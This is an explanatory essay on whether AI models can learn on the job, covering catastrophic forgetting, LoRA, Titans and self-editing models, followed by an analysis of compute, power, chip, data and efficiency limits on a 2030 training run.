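Silver and Sutton think present technology is already powerful enough, given suitable algorithms. They don't insist that learning must change the weights, because they count adapting within the context as learning from experience.

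### A child's words and a model's tokens

The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small corpora, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. Sutskever presumably had gaps like this in mind when he told Patel in an interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

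The comparison leaves out evolution. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, so its brain must come with a great deal built in. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a crude way to reach the starting point that animals inherit. Patel objects that the human genome, which he puts at three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, and it can't contain English vocabulary or the rules of chess. On his account, evolution gave humans an efficient way to learn, whereas pretraining gives models mostly knowledge. Including evolution makes the comparison fairer to the model, but it doesn't answer the sceptics, who say models lack an efficient way to learn.

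A child also sees and touches what people are talking about, and can ask questions. This must help, though the case of people blind from birth again suggests that vision can't account for most of the gap. Part of the gap comes from the breadth of the corpus, which covers dozens of languages and most academic subjects, while a 13-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows little law or chemistry.

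To judge on-the-job learning, it is better to compare a trained model with an adult when both face something new. Within a single session, GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, but models don't keep what they learn this way. When developers change the weights instead, they usually need hundreds or thousands of examples.

### Why new training erases old skills

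The obvious solution, training the model a little more on each day's work, often damages what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that they first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago and that large language models still have it. There is even some evidence that larger models forget more, in which case scaling would not help.

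A network with two weights can show the cause. Its output is w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂, and both weights are 1. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and now has to learn to output 3 for (1, 0).

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 1), should be 2 | Output for (1, 0), should be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new lesson | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On the new example only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| On both examples | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

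The second input of the new example is zero, so gradient descent never adjusts w₂. It raises w₁ to 3, which makes the old answer wrong. A solution that fits both examples exists, but training finds it only if it includes the old example again. A large model has far more weights, which makes such conflicts easier to avoid, but its skills also share weights.

Developers therefore mix old data with the new. This works, but it makes every update more expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

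W′ = W + B × A

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the added matrix BA restores the old model exactly. Karpathy mentions LoRA as a possible form for each user's personal weights. Transformer describes LoRA as good for small updates but too limited for large changes of skill.

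The brain seems to avoid the conflict by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex changes slowly. Companies also have a reason besides forgetting to keep weights fixed. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist.

### What notes and long contexts can replace

Chatbots that appear to remember their users mostly rely on stored notes. The software saves facts from earlier conversations in a database, searches it when the user returns, and puts the relevant entries into the model's context. Retrieval-augmented generation does the same with documents or web pages. Both are good at supplying facts, such as a client's dislike of green or the price agreed in March.

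They are worse at supplying skill. An editor may not be able to say why she now cuts half a second earlier, so she can't write it down. Retrieving the right note is also difficult when the new problem is worded differently from the old one. Summaries also lose reasons. Patel found that after the programming tool Claude Code compressed a long session into a summary, it would often undo an improvement it had made with him, because the summary didn't explain why they had made it.

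Keeping the full record avoids the need for a summary, and in Patel's own essay sessions the raw corrections made the model better. But the record would be long. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would take in about 160,000 tokens a day, or 20 million in six months. A million-token context would hold about six working days. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, the cache for six months would take 6.4 terabytes. A cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4's would take about 130 gigabytes, which is feasible if the work is valuable enough. Storage is therefore becoming a smaller problem than getting models to use 20 million tokens well, since their retrieval already declines before one million.

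### Weights that change while the model reads

Another approach puts learning inside the network. In the version of test-time training that Yu Sun and colleagues developed for language models in 2024, a layer's memory is itself a small network. Each new piece of text trains that small network by one step of gradient descent, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In their experiments, which used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, models with these layers kept making better predictions as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba, a well-known state-space model, stopped improving after 16,000.

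Google's Titans, from December 2024, combines such a memory with ordinary attention. Attention handles recent tokens, and the memory, M, learns to return each token's value, v, when given its key, k. Leaving out a term that carries some of each change over to later tokens, the update is

M(new) = (1 − α) × M(old) − θ × gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

Here θ sets the size of the step and α sets how fast old content fades. The gradient is large when the memory predicts badly, so surprising tokens change the memory most. For example, suppose the memory is one number, m, which predicts the value m × k for a key k, and nothing fades. If m is 0 and a token has key 1 and value 5, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 5) × 1 = −10. With θ = 0.1, m rises to 1. If m had already been 5, the gradient would have been zero and m would not have changed.

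Google reported that Titans could handle more than two million tokens and found facts hidden in long texts more accurately than the designs it was compared with. But the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tests measured memory within one text. A company could save the memory's weights between sessions, but nobody has shown that an assistant built this way improves over months. The memory also has a fixed size, so it must eventually lose some information, as the state of a state-space model does.

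Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, addresses forgetting more directly by letting different parts of a network update at different speeds. For illustration, one block might update every thousand tokens and another every million. The fast block could adapt to today's project without disturbing what the slow one had learned over a year. Google's test model, Hope, predicted text better than Titans and an ordinary transformer at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. This is promising for a new architecture, but predicting ordinary text doesn't test whether a model can learn on the job.

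### Systems that retrained themselves in 2026

The commercial systems of 2026 were simpler. Trajectory, a start-up that raised $15 million, adapts open models for each client and periodically retrains them on failures from daily use, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). One client, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants, and the conversations they have to hand to a person become data for the next round of training. Some programming tools already released frequent updates based on users' corrections. Infobae notes that success is harder to measure outside programming, a problem Trajectory shares with everyone who uses reinforcement learning.

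Researchers have also let models direct their own updates. SEAL, from 2025, writes its own training data and then trains on it. It learned new passages this way, but its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it learned later ones, another case of catastrophic forgetting. In November 2026, a team from the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights directly, without gradient descent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes eight sessions, in which the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, as they must in continual learning. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke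 themselves.

In an earlier experiment with a larger effect, GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Such a small change probably brought out an ability the model already had, much as short reinforcement learning does.

### Whether AI needs this ability

Some researchers expect the problem to go away without a special solution. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that continued scaling would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". According to Stellar Moments' summary of a February 2026 interview, Amodei thinks that broad training and million-token contexts may already be enough, and that longer contexts are an engineering problem. A model that has learned from millions of people's work may need less time than a new employee to settle into a job.

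Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, accepts that learning on the job is useful but thinks human learning and reinforcement learning differ in degree. In his view, people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does the same with worse self-assessment and more examples. He also thinks most failures have other causes, such as the model getting confused partway through a task. One *AI 2027* author expects a gradual transition in which companies add a training run on new workplace data every week, and eventually every day. Trajectory's service is an early version of this.

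Patel predicted in December 2025 that AI companies would release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but that matching people at it would take another five to ten years. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The year's published systems fit Patel's forecast better. Patel also argues, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that companies are paying to train models on web browsers and Excel in advance, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. But advance training could still make sense, because teaching Excel once and copying the result to millions of users is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, however well each one learns.

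Benchmarks provide little evidence on this dispute because each task usually starts afresh, and METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to the project. A better test would give several new employees and one AI model the same job for six months, with the same corrections, and compare them each month on new tasks from that job. The model would have notes and a long context but fixed weights, and its developer could not replace it with a newer version during the test. A second copy would be retrained regularly. If the fixed model improved as much as the employees, Amodei would be right that changing the weights is unnecessary. If it levelled off after a week but the retrained copy kept pace with the employees, frequent retraining would be enough. Patel's objection would stand if both copies levelled off while the employees kept improving. Decagon could run a narrow version now by comparing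 how often a retrained assistant and a copy with fixed weights hand conversations to a person.

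## A training run in 2030: whether compute, data and research can keep growing

Most ways of giving models a missing ability, such as retraining them every week or training them on video, require compute and fresh data, and the supply of either could stop growing. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about as large a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

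Suppose the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 400th of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP target. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it reaches 6.25 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 3.1 × 10^29 in 2029, passing the target after 3.7 years (log 400 / log 5). At the fourfold rate that Epoch AI used, it reaches the target after 4.3 years. Not every company is on this path, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with much less compute.

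### Four limits on the run

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. The table counts chips in units of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024.

| Constraint | Supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
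| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and networking, that run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long, spreading the energy over more time. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

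Latency matters because a model learns from text in batches and has to finish one before it starts the next. Each layer adds at least about 120 microseconds per batch, so a model with 1,000 layers would need 0.12 seconds per batch and could process about 200 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, a size people have attributed to GPT-4, that would be 12 quadrillion tokens, far more than the 2030 run needs.

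### Power, chips and money in 2026

Power capacity for AI has grown quickly since that estimate. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's yearly AI Index of 29.6 GW for AI data centres. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the United States to have about 30 GW for AI by 2030. If the new figure covers the whole world and half of the capacity is American, as Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes, the country is already about halfway there. Delays are a greater obstacle than cost. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but new American power plants have waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten years.

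The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If training runs also get 20% longer each year, as they did between 2010 and 2024, the compute used in a run confined to the largest site could grow 3.9-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's fourfold trend.

The run would take almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about a fifth of world production, so world production would have to reach about 100 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, as many as the highest forecast for Nvidia's H100 shipments in all of 2024. The compute in newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Broadcom's shipments grew at that rate, they would total more than 100 million H100s by late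 2029. The high-bandwidth memory in these chips could still limit production. In 2024, forecasts put its growth at 45% to 60% a year, well below the growth in compute sold since then.

Training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long while the supply of compute grows 2.5-fold, because a run's share of the supply would have to double every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so there is some room for growth. But a company with a tenth of the supply can double its share only three times. It also needs chips to serve its customers, whose demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Longer runs can delay the slowdown a little. Training compute will therefore probably grow more slowly around the end of the decade, even if chip factories have no problems.

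The cost of the run supports a similar conclusion. The run looks affordable if investors stay willing, but the growth in spending has to slow. At the 2024 price of $30,000 each, 20 million H100s would cost $600 billion. Epoch AI expected a dollar to buy eight times as much compute by 2030, which would cut the cost to $75 billion. Power would add about 40%, for a total of roughly $105 billion before buildings and networking, though a company could use the chips for several years. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. If that spending keeps rising fourfold a year, it will pass the cost of the run within one year and reach about $2.5 trillion a year within three, far more than any company has ever spent.

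### How much text is left

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Training once on 500 trillion tokens would support a run of up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of 2 × 10^29. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, had estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if their datasets kept growing at the same pace.

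Much of the web is also poor training material. Filtering for FineWeb, an open collection, removed about 85% of the tokens. The same filter would cut 500 trillion tokens to 75 trillion.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in 2023, using models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Their formula is

D = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

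where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, R* is a constant of about 15.4, and D is the amount of fresh text that would have helped as much. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, so almost nothing is lost. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Sixteen passes over 75 trillion good tokens would therefore be worth about 800 trillion fresh ones, almost exactly what the run needs. However, the developer would have to pay to process 1,200 trillion tokens, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for a model thousands of times larger.

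Images and video could also add about 400 trillion tokens of training data, nearly as much as the text. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens for each image or second. It is uncertain whether this data would improve a model's language or reasoning, because there has been little research on how skills carry over between kinds of data.

### Synthetic data and its limits

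Models can also write their own training text. This works best when software can check the result, as in the training of R1-Zero. For other subjects, Epoch AI suggested letting a model reason at length, so that its text is as good as the direct output of a model trained with ten times the compute. The larger model would then be trained on that text. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, writing the text would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. DeepMind accepted a much higher ratio for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from its own games, using about 100 times as much compute to play the games as to train on them.

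Relying too heavily on synthetic text can make models worse, a problem called model collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model writes 1,000 new documents with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a second model trained only on those documents could not learn it. Over several generations, more and more rare material disappears. Keeping the original text in the training mixture prevents this, but then synthetic text only supplements human writing.

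Evidence from pretraining supports this. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the 2026 AI Index found that mixing real and synthetic data can speed up training but does not produce better models than high-quality real data alone. Training on synthetic data alone worked only in narrow or small-scale settings. Synthetic data will therefore probably add most to the supply of text in mathematics and programming.

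### The AI100 panel's judgement

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. The report's first conclusion, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that scaling brought the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which moves the frontier towards reasoning. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel also sees a shortage of new, high-quality data, considers compute for the largest models too expensive, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. Hooker, who had predicted the slow death of scaling a year earlier, was one of the panel's twelve members.

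The panel is partly right about the inputs. A training run in 2030 would need more text than a single pass over the web can supply, and the report says "AI is not yet paying its way", so investors may lose patience. But the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in the same month show that pretraining was improving quickly again, so the panel's account of a shift from pretraining to reasoning fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026.

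The report is also less pessimistic than the headline about it, warning that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the pace holds. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, was to ask in a talk at Stanford that month why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

### Better methods in place of compute

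A new method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute helps a developer as much as tripling the budget would. Genewein and colleagues therefore multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute.

Gains in efficiency could in principle replace the 2030 run. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and only methods improved, the time needed to match a 400-fold increase in compute would depend heavily on how fast they improved.

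| Efficiency gain per year | Years to match 400 times the compute |
|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 9.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.5 |
| 6-fold | 3.3 |

The highest rate comes from a 2025 study that Genewein and colleagues cite. The lowest follows from the small-scale experiment on data and model recipes, whose two gains multiply to 44-fold over six years. All these rates come from a period when compute was growing. Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a freeze on compute would probably slow efficiency gains too.

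A start-up called Magic claims a much larger jump in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), which reports that its method needs less than a tenth of the compute of the leading open models. Magic measured loss per byte on text it had kept out of training. On private code, a model trained for about $0.5 million matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a 48th of the compute. Magic attributes this to dozens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. It also says many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones.

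These are the company's own figures. An outside firm, Fireworks, helped to check the rival models' scores, but Magic does not report an outside test of its own model. The advantage also varies by rival. It was 127-fold over DeepSeek-V4-Pro on worked solutions to mathematics problems, but 15-fold over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Magic concentrates on code and AI research and gives less weight to subjects such as local news, so its choice of data could account for part of the lead. Some rivals may also have trained smaller models on more text than was efficient, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Magic credits two other recent models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, with gains of 2.5 and 3.3 times over Kimi K2, which are much closer to the ordinary yearly trend.

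### Could AI find the missing architecture?

If progress needs another invention as important as the transformer, AI systems might make it themselves. Pachocki has suggested that AI could be driving such research as soon as 2027. The task suits reinforcement learning in one respect, because software can measure the loss of a new design exactly. But each measurement takes a training run. A thousand trials at 10^21 FLOP each would use 10^24 FLOP, which a large company can easily supply. At 10^24 FLOP each, they would use 10^27, twice the compute assumed for the largest run of 2025. The smaller trials could miss a design that, like the transformer, shows its full advantage only at scale.

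AI research would keep speeding itself up without limit only if each improvement led to another at least as large. If a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 1%, which brings another 0.1%, the total is about 11.1% and the process dies out. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By the same arithmetic, each improvement would be a tenth to a fifth as large as the one before, and the later improvements would together add 11% to 25% to the original gain. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

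Naam's argument is strong against an imminent explosion but gives less reason to expect a lasting plateau, because a single good invention could end a plateau even if it led to no others. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI's help is already useful, though the models METR entered in the NanoGPT speedrun made only small gains. So far there is evidence that AI can help people improve existing methods, but little evidence that it can find a replacement for the transformer.

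### Deliberate limits

People could also choose to slow progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that compute, data, power and investment will keep growing through 2030, and lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most likely reasons the trend would break. Local opposition is already growing. In the week before the AI100 report, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. Developers can avoid some of this opposition by spreading a training run over several sites, but the votes still make it harder to build as fast as the forecasts assume.

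AI ability would not stay fixed for long under a limit on compute. If every company kept its runs below 5 × 10^26 FLOP and methods improved threefold a year, after three years a run at the limit would be equivalent to one with 27 times the compute using the original methods. Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would also restrict gains from better pretraining methods, but not gains from reinforcement learning. Under either limit, progress in public models could level off while the underlying methods still had room to improve. Researchers could check for that room by testing whether new methods kept lowering the loss at a fixed amount of compute in the small training runs that a limit would still allow.
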